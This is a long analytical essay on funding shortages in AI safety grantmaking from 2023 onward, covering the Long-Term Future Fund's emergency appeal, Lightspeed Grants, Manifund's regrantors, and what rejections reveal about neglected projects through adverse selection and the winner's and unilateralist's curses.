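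The result depends on the $1 million a month, since every step after the first is simple arithmetic. Zhang and Parikh based that rate on the bar the fund had adopted after November 2022. They credited the estimate behind it to Bergal, who had looked at the funding gaps and spare resources of people working on the long-term future, but they didn't publish Bergal's working. The $1 million is roughly what it cost each month to fund every incoming application above that bar. According to Zhang, the LTFF had tried in 2021 and 2022 to keep its bar about level with Open Philanthropy's.

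This is a reasonable way to set a target, because if the LTFF has to reject projects that are better than the ones other funders accept, some of the field's money is going to the wrong projects. But the $4.1 million only measures how far the LTFF had fallen behind the rest of the field. It doesn't answer other questions, such as how much it would cost to fund every project that does some good.

Other figures from the fund lead to different estimates of its shortage that summer. At the 2022 bar of 2.0, which cost $7.5 million, the same steps produce a gap of $5.6 million. The list of fictional grants puts the cost of the 2.5 bar at $5 million, which would make the gap $3.1 million. Neither calculation counts the fund's reserves and firm promises, which together came to about $1 million and would reduce the $3.1 million gap to about $2.1 million.

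### What the managers wanted to fund

The managers were not equally sure that the fund needed the whole $4.1 million. Habryka considered the next $1.3 million "among the best historical grant opportunities" of his time as a grantmaker. Donors would have had to give only $430,000 of that, with the match covering the rest. He was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million. He also had reservations about the LTFF and had not been raising money for it in public. In Zhang's question thread, he added that the fund had too few staff to make good use of a very large sum.

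Lawrence Chan, a new guest manager who worked at the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), thought the fund "could sure use an extra $2-3m". He had just read a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them. The LTFF had accepted a similar share before the shortage. From January 2022 to April 2023 it accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50% excluding those it rejected without a full evaluation. (The 30% rate for the year to March 2023 divides grants by all applications received, some of which the fund may not have decided.) Chan's impression is therefore good evidence that applications had not become worse, but it comes from one person and one batch.

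Many of the applications Habryka had in mind came from graduates of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. They wanted to continue the research they had started there, and he thought their proposals were better than usual and could not wait. The LTFF had given SERI MATS $316,000 in June 2022, so it had helped train some of the people it now couldn't afford to support.

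An anonymous questioner asked why Open Philanthropy didn't fund these projects if they were so good. Bergal replied that Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical AI safety research at the time, though it might support some of the SERI MATS graduates in other ways. Habryka guessed that if most of the LTFF's grantees applied to Open Philanthropy, they would either wait many months or quickly be told to try funders like the LTFF. Parikh was looking for ways to share applications with Open Philanthropy, but understood that it did not want to commit to evaluating the ones the LTFF liked but couldn't fund.

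Some donors doubted that the shortage was as urgent as the appeal made it sound. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later. One commenter calculated that this implied an interest rate of 160% a year, and asked why the LTFF didn't borrow against the donations it expected in December, or pay half of each stipend now and the rest later. Daniel Eth, another guest manager, replied that extra money would fund additional people, not larger grants for the same ones. Zhang was willing to borrow against firm promises, but not against donations that might never come. If large donors did give in December, most of the harm would come from delay, but a delay of a few months can lead a new researcher to take another job.

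A LessWrong user told the fund's managers that they would have donated $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not suspected that AI safety work really helps companies build more powerful AI. With the match, that gift would have come to $900,000 to $1.2 million, most of what Habryka was confident the fund could use well.

### Applicants who did not know they were waiting

The fund told its donors about the hold before it had told all of the applicants. A reader asked the managers whether they had notified applicants, having just spoken to one who knew nothing about it. Another applicant had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months, and heard nothing. The fund apologised for missing the emails and said that a message explaining the situation should just have arrived. Bergal had already apologised to applicants in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* for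 the fund's unreliability since the collapse of FTX.

In September, Zhang explained that the lack of money was making decisions even slower. The managers were holding applications back and spending time trying to refer them to other funders, and Zhang was putting fundraising ahead of answering applicants. Eth thought the higher bar itself slowed decisions, because the managers now had to choose between better projects and deliberated longer over each.

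The LTFF's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, although that was about the average wait. Ryan Carey, a commenter, suggested that if the fund couldn't manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy might look elsewhere. Zhang called the criticism "very fair". Parikh disagreed, because the fund had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in sixteen months with mostly part-time staff and he had heard similar complaints about its peers. Habryka blamed the delays on a roughly fivefold rise in applications over one or two years. Another commenter replied that a fund should have adapted its systems in that time.

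Zhang also mentioned that people had been talking since early 2022 about replacing the LTFF with a different organisation. In 2026, EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

One reader asked the managers to publish the projects on hold with their scores, so that donors could fund individual projects directly. Parikh asked whether the reader needed to know who the applicants were, and offered an invented example of an application, but the reader wanted real ones. Without them, outsiders could not check the managers' judgement of how good the projects were.

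### The end of the emergency

On 13 September, two weeks after the appeal, Linch and calebp reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more. By the August calculation, the fund was still $2.9 million short. It could give out about $550,000 a month, a little over half the ideal rate. That amount would pay for everything at the $1 million level in the table and about half of what the $5 million level added.

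Zhang's change of mind suggests that the fund's target was a level it wanted to reach, and that only the first $2 million or so was urgently needed, which is where Habryka had drawn the line. The quick response also suggests that the LTFF could have avoided some of the shortage by asking earlier. Parikh had expected individuals to give $700,000 in six months without an appeal. Zhang hoped the bar would return to about Open Philanthropy's level by October if the fundraising continued to go well.

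On 21 December Zhang announced that the LTFF had claimed all $3.5 million of Open Philanthropy's matching money. Other donors must have given at least $1.75 million to unlock that, so the fund had received at least $5.25 million of the $6.2 million it had wanted by the end of January. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its match on the same terms.

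## 2023 onwards: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund and the gap between money asked and money given

While the LTFF was spending the last of its reserves in June 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure opened a new round called Lightspeed Grants, with $5 million to give away. About 600 people and organisations applied. They asked for about $150 million in total, or $350 million if every applicant got the most it could use. Some of the gap between these requests and the budget was good work that lacked money, but probably only a small part.

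### What Lightspeed Grants paid out

Habryka, who ran the round, had been making grants for more than five years and thought applicants waited too long. Lightspeed Grants therefore had a form that took an hour or two to fill in, and anyone could ask for between $5,000 and $5 million. Most applicants would hear within 60 days, and SFF's Speculators could answer urgent requests within 14. Jaan Tallinn was the main funder, and about five evaluators divided the money. Habryka also disliked "donor chicken", in which each donor holds back to see whether another will pay first, so the evaluators used a version of the S-process that refunds overlapping gifts. If four evaluators each wanted to give a project the same $1,000, each got $750 back to spend on other projects.

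One rejected applicant posted the totals from the rejection email under the essay *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023) and concluded that Lightspeed could fund only about 3% of applications. But that figure is the share of requested dollars it could fund ($5 million of $150 million, or 3.3%). The share of applications depends on which ones the evaluators chose. A single $5 million request would have used up the whole budget, while grants at the $5,000 minimum could have gone to all 600 applicants.

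The round was also bigger than planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which published the results alongside its own, listed $9.62 million in Lightspeed recommendations for 95 projects.

| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Recommended | Applied for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 95 | about 600 | 16% |
| Dollars, against default requests | $9.62 million | about $150 million | 6% |
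| Dollars, against maximum requests | $9.62 million | about $350 million | 3% |

The share of applications is so much higher because the average grant was about $101,000 and the average default request was $250,000.

In a later discussion, *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Habryka recalled that Lightspeed reversed some rejections after more money arrived. SFF's list probably shows which ones. A first tranche gave $5.67 million to 68 projects. A second topped up many of those and gave $1.92 million to 27 new projects, including $111,000 for a review of alignment methods and $86,000 for interpretability research. If the new projects are the reversed rejections, they are direct evidence of good work that had lacked only money, although they account for about 1% of the $150 million.

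Habryka's estimate of the shortage was larger. He had found $15–20 million in applications that met the bar he had used in earlier SFF and LTFF rounds, and guessed that with more time he would have found another $5–10 million. Subtracting what the round paid out leaves a shortfall of $5–20 million, whereas subtracting grants from total requests gives $140 million. Even Habryka's range is too high for the whole field, because SFF's own round recommended another $9.16 million in the same half-year, some of it to the same applicants. He was also only one of the evaluators, and was looking for more donors at the time.

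A commenter on Wentworth's essay used a rough model to estimate that the round had drawn $2–3 million in high-quality requests, less than its budget. The model's range ran from $25,000 to $25 million, so it doesn't rule out Habryka's figure.

Lightcone did not run a second round. The first had paid honoraria of $20,000 to five evaluators and taken about eight months of staff time, and Habryka thought continuing would need about $500,000 a year, roughly 5% of what the round had distributed. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone it would fund only its work on LessWrong, and Lightcone was also dealing with a lawsuit from FTX. So Lightspeed ended partly for lack of money to run the round and evaluate applications, rather than for grants.

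### Wentworth's argument and the replies

In July 2023, before the round had paid out, Wentworth wrote that alignment funding had become scarce within a month or two. He had an LTFF grant but was not a grantmaker, and he relied mostly on conversations with grantmakers. For years they had said they could fund every project they found promising and still have money left. Now he had heard that Lightspeed had far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the LTFF could no longer fund everything it liked. He suspected that alignment's new prominence was attracting researchers faster than donors, and didn't know whether that would last.

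If Wentworth was right, donors who had stayed away because the field had plenty of money should now give, and some people planning to do research might do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating. Grants to train newcomers would make less sense, since the field no longer had enough money for the people already in it. He also suggested that applicants might improve their chances by asking for less, although grantmakers had always told him that most people asked for too little.

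Several commenters agreed from experience. One who helped run FAR AI, a research non-profit, said it could definitely use more money, but would still rather hire someone above its bar than have that person earn and donate. Another thought the shortage began with the collapse of FTX, because the Future Fund's low bar had encouraged many people to enter the field and they were still there when its money disappeared. A third cited a spreadsheet in which AI safety funding had been flat for two years while the number of researchers grew by about 30% a year, which would mean that funding per researcher had fallen by about 40%.

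The main disagreement was over whether there was too little money or too few people to give it away. Open Philanthropy staff had told one commenter at a conference that they didn't have enough qualified grantmakers to hand out money quickly. Someone else replied that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar after FTX collapsed because there was less money overall, which is what a funder does when money is the limit. Both accounts could be true, because a funder can raise its bar and still miss projects above it that nobody has read.

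A shortage of grantmakers' time hurts small projects most. By one commenter's count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, and the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. If grants from both funders take about as long to evaluate, Open Philanthropy gives out about 35 times as much money per hour of evaluation. The commenter therefore thought it might be easier for a well-known organisation to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than for an individual to get $10,000 from the LTFF.

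Wentworth also posted *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader said that the LTFF had $2 million in the bank. An LTFF manager replied that the balance was about $1.8 million and included money the fund had already promised. The reader accepted this, but had asked for better evidence than a bank balance, such as a list of 20 more grants, worth $10 million in all, that the managers would really like to make.

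Commenters also argued about whether more money would help regardless of who gave it. Wentworth preferred no government funding to a lot of it, because he thought politicians could not tell useful alignment research from useless, so weak projects would come to dominate the field and set its standards. Others replied that machine learning had progressed well on public money, and that France's many permanent public research posts had helped it win 13 of 66 Fields Medals in mathematics. Wentworth answered that alignment is unusually hard to check, and that researchers get the least feedback on the most dangerous problems. On that view, a careless funder would have done harm by meeting some of the $150 million in requests.

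### Why requests overstate the need

Adding up requests counts many projects more than once. When Lightspeed Grants opened, a reader asked whether organisations applying to SFF should also apply to Lightspeed. Habryka answered that Lightspeed was a kind of spin-off from SFF, meant partly to compete with it. Lightcone had also made Lightspeed's form so similar to the LTFF's that another reader thanked it. Applying to all three funders therefore made sense and took little extra effort. The overlap was big enough that SFF waited for Lightspeed to set its grant amounts before settling its own, to avoid overpaying anyone who had applied to both.

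According to SFF's list, at least 11 of the 95 projects that Lightspeed funded also received a recommendation in SFF's own round, and they received 23% of Lightspeed's money. One was the LTFF, which got $197,659 from Lightspeed and $564,000 from SFF. A researcher who had applied to both the LTFF and Lightspeed could therefore be counted twice in Lightspeed's total, once directly and once through the LTFF's request.

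To see how far this can distort the totals, suppose that ten projects each need $100,000 and each asks the same three funders for the full amount. Only six are worth funding, and the funders coordinate so that each funds two of them.

| | Number | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, adding up the three funders' reports | 30 | $3,000,000 |
| Projects, counted once | 10 | $1,000,000 |
| Projects worth funding | 6 | $600,000 |
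| Grants made | 6 | $600,000 |

If three funders each turn down $800,000 in requests by rejecting eight of their ten applicants, their accurate reports will add up to $2.4 million in unmet requests, even if every good project has been funded.

If the funders don't talk, all three may choose the same two projects. They then pay $600,000 for work that costs $200,000, and four good projects get nothing. Their reports would show the same number of applications, grants and dollars as if they had coordinated, so nobody could tell from the totals whether they had.

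Other things inflate the totals too:

- **Maximum requests.** Lightspeed's applicants gave both a default and a maximum amount, and the maximum total was more than twice as large. A project that could use $500,000 may do most of its good with the first $200,000.
- **Budgets for several years.** In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million for three years. Comparing a request like that with one year's spending makes the need look about three times too big.
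- **Work in other fields.** Lightspeed welcomed applications outside its focus areas, and its grants include $60,000 for a project on vegan nutrition and $72,000 for Lantern Bioworks, a company working on bacteria that prevent tooth decay. Some of the $150 million had nothing to do with AI safety.
- **Projects that no informed funder wants.** More money would not and should not pay for these.

### Whom the totals leave out

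Totals of money requested also leave out people who need funding but don't apply. Soon after the Lightspeed figures came out, one researcher commented that it would be best not to seek funding for the time being, and planned to do interpretability work as a volunteer for at least six months. News of the shortage had discouraged this person from applying, so later totals would not include their need. Another commenter had tried to find a job at an established organisation or funding for independent research, and ended up at a company that works on making AI more capable.

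Some people are unsure whether they can ask for support. In 2023, Rob Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, had ideas for experiments and contacts at leading AI companies, but was unsure whether to request a desk and access to a model. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, regrantor Joel Becker paid Long $7,200 for five weeks of research so that Long would not have to spend the time applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million.

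The organisation Nonlinear received about 500 applications for its own funding round in 2023 and found that most of the applicants had not applied to other effective altruism funders such as the LTFF. Organisations that already have funders tend to apply to several at once, but many newcomers seem to apply to only one. Adding the LTFF's, SFF's and Lightspeed's requests together may therefore count the same established organisations three times, but it may also leave out hundreds of newcomers.

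### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund began in early 2023 as the charitable arm of the forecasting website Manifold Markets. That May it met an anonymous donor who had liked the FTX Future Fund's regranting and offered about $1.5 million to repeat it. Manifund launched the programme with 14 regrantors, each with a budget of $50,000 to $400,000. The donor chose five well-known people for the large budgets. Manifund paid for the small ones itself, mostly from an SFF grant, and used them to try out people with little or no grantmaking record.

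Until the last two weeks of 2023, much of the donor's money for the large budgets looked likely to go unspent, Manifund wrote in its review of the year. The regrantors were busy, and $400,000 was too little to justify spending much time looking for projects. The exception was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who made nine grants and got a bigger budget. Then several regrantors recommended grants at once, the money ran out, and Manifund had to turn down two grants it would otherwise have approved.

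In the autumn of 2023, the LTFF had more good applications than it could afford to fund, while the five expert regrantors had money they hadn't found time to spend. Giving money to the LTFF would probably have achieved much more than giving the regrantors bigger budgets.

Manifund has grown quickly since then:

| | Sent to projects | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.06 million | 88 |
| 2024 | roughly $3 million | roughly 120 |
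| 2025 | about $5.9 million | 144 |
| 2026, to 1 November | about $7.05 million | about 167 |

The 2024 figures come from subtracting the other years from the all-time totals Manifund displayed in late November 2026 ($18 million and 520 projects), so they could be somewhat off. The table includes forecasting, biosecurity and other causes as well as AI safety. It also includes money from other funds. One of them, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, gave $1.75 million through its Manifund account in 2025 and $2.77 million in 2026 up to 1 November. The 2026 amount is more than a third of that year's total in the table. Adding the fund's spending to Manifund's would count this money twice.

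Regrantors account for $5.64 million of the $18 million. For the 2025 programme, Manifund raised $2.25 million and started with ten regrantors, each with at least $100,000. It looked for regrantors who lacked easy access to other funding and could find projects that Open Philanthropy didn't know about. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from that cycle, which ran until June 2026 and used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. The average grant was about $14,000, but more than half the money went to eight projects.

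The regrantors' published reasons show how some of this work had gone unfunded. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk* because it had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem". Nanda also asked Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, to apply. Five regrantors then gave it $365,000, the largest total of the cycle. A count of requests on the site before Nanda's invitation would have missed Forethought.

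Manifund's best evidence that its regrantors found good work early is Timaeus, an interpretability research group. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with the research organisation Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant to date. Manifund calculated that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

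We can infer little from this calculation about what would have happened without Manifund. In the same half-year, SFF recommended $426,000 for Timaeus and Lightspeed recommended $29,400. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* claims only that its regrantors were the group's first funders, though not its biggest, which let it start months earlier. By that account, Timaeus would still have been funded without Manifund, but later.

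### Public proposals that drew no money

Outsiders can read the proposals posted on Manifund, whereas the LTFF kept its applications private. In 2023, people posted 150 proposals and Manifund made 54 grants, some of which its regrantors had initiated, so at least 96 proposals received no funding through the site that year.

Many of the unfunded proposals on Manifund probably did not deserve funding. Manifund wrote that many of the projects did not seem useful or were a poor fit for the site. But going unfunded there is weaker evidence against a project than rejection by a fund that has read the proposal, because nobody is obliged to read proposals on Manifund. It had one full-time and one half-time employee in 2023, and its regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves. About 40 unaffiliated donors gave a total of $95,000, and the largest gave $25,000, so a proposal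 for a full year's salary had little chance of reaching its target from small donors alone.

Proposers may also have found money elsewhere, which the site might not show. Lightcone Commons now imports applications from Manifund, the LTFF and grantmaking.ai, so a project can wait in several queues without further work from its founder. It can look abandoned in one queue while evaluators are considering it in another. People whose work was too sensitive to publish never appeared on the site, because Manifund advised them to apply to other funders.

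Proposals can also go unfunded when money is available. In September 2026 the Falcon Fund, led by the Manifund regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, was advertising $500,000, mostly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000, with decisions in about a week. It had given $140,000 to five projects in the five months since its launch.

The site can also lead donors to projects that are easy to overlook. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* gives the example of Neuronpedia, which began as a $2,500 proposal and now provides interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Manifund plans to look for people who have not applied, possibly by building a database of everyone who works in AI safety and using language models to suggest who should apply. It could also write to the people behind a random sample of unfunded proposals and ask whether they found other money, did the work unpaid or gave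 it up.

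## What a rejection says about a project

A donor who finds an unfunded proposal on Manifund has to guess why nobody has paid for it yet. Better-informed funders may already have read it and said no. Because of this adverse selection, projects still looking for money tend to be worse than they look. Zhang warned new grantmakers and wealthy donors about the problem in August 2023, in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch 2023). (Longtermists try to improve the far future, and many of them fund AI safety for that reason.) If most rejected projects deserved rejection, a long list of rejections is poor evidence that good work goes unfunded.

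### Why funders turn projects down

Zhang gave nine examples, most of them from the LTFF, with details changed or cases merged to protect the applicants. Some applications looked good until an expert saw them. One academic proposed research on preventing existential catastrophes that the application described as a new line of work. No LTFF manager knew the area, so Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said such work was common in that field. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from the perspective of a discipline that rarely deals with it, and an academic in the general field thought the applicant's publications lacked rigour.

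In other cases the managers knew something about the applicant that a donor reading the proposal online would not have seen. One applicant had already received a grant, produced no results, and never explained why. Others had produced mediocre results, which Zhang thought was perhaps the most common reason on the list. Another grantmaker had serious doubts about the competence of a project leader who wanted to work in a sensitive field. Zhang also investigated rumours about an applicant and found enough to refuse the grant. The kinds of problem Zhang had in mind included plagiarism and faked data.

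Zhang picked the examples partly because they involved possible harm, so they are not typical. The LTFF and other funders reject projects mainly because they don't expect the results to justify the cost, a judgement that shifts with the funding bar.

Zhang had begun looking into some warning signs in an applicant's history when another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the feared problems had appeared. If the other grantmaker had waited for the LTFF's opinion, a sound project might have gone unfunded.

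Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Zhang once wrote detailed feedback for someone but, on advice, didn't send it. The LTFF did not publish its reasons either, because some rested on private information and because a funder that criticises an individual in public can look like a bully. Zhang also feared that other funders would copy a published rejection, even though it was a subjective judgement. But other funders often didn't ask whether the LTFF had rejected a project, and applicants didn't always mention it.

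A new funder therefore has trouble telling whether existing funders never looked at a project or rejected it for good reasons, bad reasons, or reasons that don't matter to the new funder.

### The odds after a rejection

Suppose 100 people apply to a fund called Alder, and 25 of their projects are good. Alder reads every application and accepts 80% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones. On average it funds 20 good projects and 7.5 bad ones, an acceptance rate of 27.5%, which is close to the LTFF's 30% in the year to March 2023.

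Alder's 72.5 rejections include 5 good projects, so a rejected project has a 6.9% chance (5 ÷ 72.5) of being good, down from 25% before anyone had read the application.

Suppose a second fund, Birch, judges the projects Alder rejected. Birch is as accurate as Alder and doesn't know what Alder decided. It rejects 1 of the 5 good projects and 60.75 of the 67.5 bad ones, so a project both funds rejected has a 1.6% chance of being good. If Birch simply copies Alder, its rejection adds no information, and the chance stays at 6.9%. If Birch copies Alder half the time and judges for itself the other half, the chance is 4.5%.

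Suppose instead that Alder can afford only half the projects it likes and chooses which of those to fund at random. It then rejects 15 good projects and 71.25 bad ones, so the chance that a rejected project is good rises to 17.4%. The result is the same if Alder has enough money but has time to read only half the applications and rejects the rest unread.

What helps a later funder most is knowing why Alder said no:

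| What a later funder knows | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---|
| Nobody has read the application | 25% |
| Alder read it and thought it was not good enough | 6.9% |
| Alder and Birch both thought so, independently | 1.6% |
| Alder rejected it and could afford half its picks, but gave no reason | 17.4% |
| Alder wanted to fund it but had no money left | 72.7% |

These percentages all come from invented accuracy rates, and they change a lot if the funders are less accurate. If Alder and Birch each accept 60% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones, the chance that a rejected project is good is 14.3% after one rejection and 7.7% after two. The percentages also depend on the starting share of good projects. With Alder's original accuracy and 50 good projects out of 100, the chance after one rejection is 18.2%.

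The example also assumes that projects are either good or bad, that both funds agree on what "good" means, and that applicants don't improve their proposals between applications. Random choice is also unrealistic, because a fund that runs out of money usually drops the projects it likes least. The ones it couldn't afford would therefore be somewhat worse than 72.7% suggests.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because AI safety funders know one another and often defer to each other's decisions. A commenter on Zhang's post had heard of funders who reasoned that if a project was in the LTFF's area and the LTFF hadn't funded it, something must be wrong with it. Other donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would do the same, but more slowly. The manager found that the LTFF had already rejected some of them. Another commenter,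 Michael Dickens, suggested deferring more in fields where most evaluators do their own checking, and checking more where most of them defer. The example supports this advice, because Birch's rejection gives a third funder a lot of information if Birch read the application and none if it copied another funder's decision.

### The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse

A funder that likes a project others have rejected should also trust its own judgement less. If Birch judges Alder's 72.5 rejects, it will like 4 good projects and 6.75 bad ones, so only 37% of its picks will be good, compared with 73% if it had read the applications first.

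This is a form of the winner's curse, which three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described in 1971, according to the economist Richard Thaler (1988). They noticed that the sites their company won at auction usually held less oil than they had hoped. According to a book extract in Fortune (2025), the company won only when it bid the most, which was when its geologists had been especially optimistic. Thaler suggested auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will very probably be below the coins' value, but the winner will pay too much.

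In March 2026, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, applied the idea to grants in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*. If other funders could have paid for a project, a grant makes a difference only when none of them wanted to. So a grantmaker who looks for projects that would otherwise get nothing will mostly find projects that others didn't want to fund. Stein-Perlman suggests asking other grantmakers and experts what they know, though they may have to keep some of it secret. Stein-Perlman also warns that many of the post's points come from reasoning rather than experience.

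In an auction, the winner pays for the mistake, but a bad grant can also harm people who had no part in the decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed such cases in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take some action alone, all of them want to do good, and each relies on their own judgement. The action will go ahead if only the most optimistic of them approves, so harmful actions will happen too often even though nobody is selfish or biased. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it.

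If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful action, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five independent funders that each accept 10% of bad projects, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The next table shows what happens to the 100 applications when every funder reads all of them and has enough money:

| Independent funders | Good projects with a backer (of 25) | Bad projects with a backer (of 75) |
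|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 24.0 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 30.7 |

The second funder backs four good projects that the first rejected, along with about seven bad ones. The next three funders together back one more good project and about 16 more bad ones.

As remedies, Bostrom and his co-authors proposed sharing information, requiring a higher estimated value before acting alone, or voting. If a project needed the support of three of the five funders, about 23.6 of the good projects and only 0.6 of the bad ones would get money. But all five would have to read every application, and evaluators were already short of time.

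The curse also works in reverse when any one person can stop an action. If all five funders refused to fund any project that one of them had rejected, a good project would have a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of being funded. About 8 of the 25 good projects would get money, far fewer than if Alder had decided alone. A funder that treats every earlier rejection as final moves the field towards this outcome.

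Bostrom and colleagues conceded that it isn't clear whether history would have gone better if everyone had followed their advice to conform, since much of what people now regard as progress began with dissenters. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main argument, citing examples such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It also argues that people already defer too much, partly because dissenters lose funding and promotion. One reader replied that the curse applies to effective altruists more than to most groups, because they broadly agree on what the common good is. The case for caution also depends on how much harm a bad project can do.

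### Missed successes and harmful grants

In the comments on Zhang's post, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen doubted that Manifund should spend much effort on adverse selection. He thought grantmaking was more like investing in very young companies, where one Facebook pays for 99 failures, than like admitting students to Harvard, where every bad choice lowers the quality of the class.

Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, pointed out that a grant can do active harm, while an investor can lose only the investment. For example, a funder might support someone whose combative, unconvincing campaigning for AI safety puts people off, or someone who is careless with dangerous information.

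Chen agreed that this mattered, but thought its weight depended on how large and how common the successes and the harms were. He gave two possible distributions for 100 projects:

| | Big successes | Harmful projects | The rest | Total if all 100 get money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare success, mild harm | 1 worth +1,000 | 4 worth −100 each | about 0 | +600 |
| Severe harm | 2 worth +1,000 each | 3 worth −1,000 each | about 0 | −1,000 |

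In the first distribution, Chen expected funding widely to do much better than trying to pick the ten best projects. A careful funder that picked ten and avoided every harmful one would have to find the big success more than 60% of the time to beat +600. That would be hard if the best projects look unpromising at the start, as Chen believed. His example was Manifold Markets, which the start-up programme Y Combinator had turned down.

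However, a funder may only have enough money for ten of the 100 projects. Choosing ten at random yields +60 on average, while a careful funder that avoids the harmful projects and finds the big success 20% of the time averages +200. Chen's argument therefore works best for a funder with more money than good projects, and in August 2023 the LTFF had more good projects than money.

Careful selection matters much more in the second distribution, as Chen himself said. A funder that stopped all three harmful projects would end up with +1,000 even if it also stopped one of the two successes.

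Chen's only evidence for preferring the first distribution was his intuition and the story of Manifold. Manifund has since published some of its most successful grants, including early money for ChinaTalk, a publication that was part-time and now has five full-time staff. These are good evidence that small early grants can have very good results, but a list of the best grants doesn't show how many others did harm.

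Some later grantmakers have agreed with Chen. EA Funds describes the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, as "tolerant of failure" and expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing. Stein-Perlman also thinks that a grantmaker who recommends only carefully investigated projects will miss some great ones when evaluators are short of time. The exception is a project that could do serious harm beyond wasting the money, which is close to Kaufman's view.

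Stein-Perlman mainly advises worrying less about projects near the funding bar. Suppose a project at the bar produces $1 million of value for $1 million. Finding a new project ten times as good, and getting it the $1 million, adds $9 million of value. Correctly accepting a project 1.5 times as good as the bar, or rejecting one that is half as good, adds only $500,000. If that is right, the number of rejected projects matters much less than whether any of them were exceptional.

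### What funders tell one another

Scott Alexander, who gives small grants through the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked Zhang why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for asking about applicants. Zhang was working on one. Parikh said the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes semi-systematically for about a year, but data protection made this hard for most applications. Chen thought such checks were worth the delay for grants above about $50,000. Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on two of its roughly 20 grants.

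The commenter Yellow objected that most of Zhang's reasons for not publishing rejections were also reasons not to share them privately. Yellow thought that a judgement by one of Zhang's acquaintances should not spread through a "whisper network", and that funders should make serious misconduct public and otherwise decide for themselves.

Zhang replied that funders should share what another funder can't easily find out, such as the quality of private work, character problems that an investigation has found, or an outside expert's opinion that an idea isn't new. Zhang said they should not report that a proposal missed their bar, or that an applicant's public research was poor if the other funder can judge that research itself. In the example, this would make Birch more accurate without making it copy Alder.

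Small donors mostly don't have access to such conversations. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, advised them to give where they have local knowledge. Opportunities that everyone can recognise as excellent probably get money already, so any that still need it are ones that others chose not to fund fully. If a donor knows that a project lacks funding because others haven't heard of it, adverse selection isn't a problem.

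### Which rejections are evidence of neglect

A rejection is strong evidence of neglect when the funder wanted to support the project but didn't have the money. Examples are the projects that SFF endorsed beyond its 2025 budget and the grants that the LTFF put on hold in 2023. The evidence is stronger if the funder named the projects, or at least counted them, before asking for donations, because a funder that is raising money has a reason to overstate how good its rejected projects were.

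When a grantmaker rejects a project without reading the application properly, the rejection is evidence of a shortage of evaluators, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the project. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), Alexander wrote that he had passed over several AI alignment applications because he couldn't fully evaluate them, though his most common reason for rejecting projects was lack of money. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), after funding 42 of 654 applications, he gave similar reasons, including too little time to investigate in enough depth, conflicts of interest and too little money. The programme funds work in many fields, including crop genetics and kidney donation, so its 612 rejections can't be used to measure how neglected AI safety is.

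One commenter on Zhang's post, Niki Kotsenko, asked what share of rejections comes from bad applicants, bad proposals, a poor fit with the funder or a lack of money. Nobody in the discussion knew, but the LTFF's acceptance rates give a partial answer. From January 2022 to April 2023, it accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those it fully evaluated, so about 25% of applications, or roughly 40% of rejections, failed without a full evaluation. Some of these were probably outside the fund's remit or plainly hopeless, so 25% is an upper limit on the share of applications the LTFF turned away because it was short of time.

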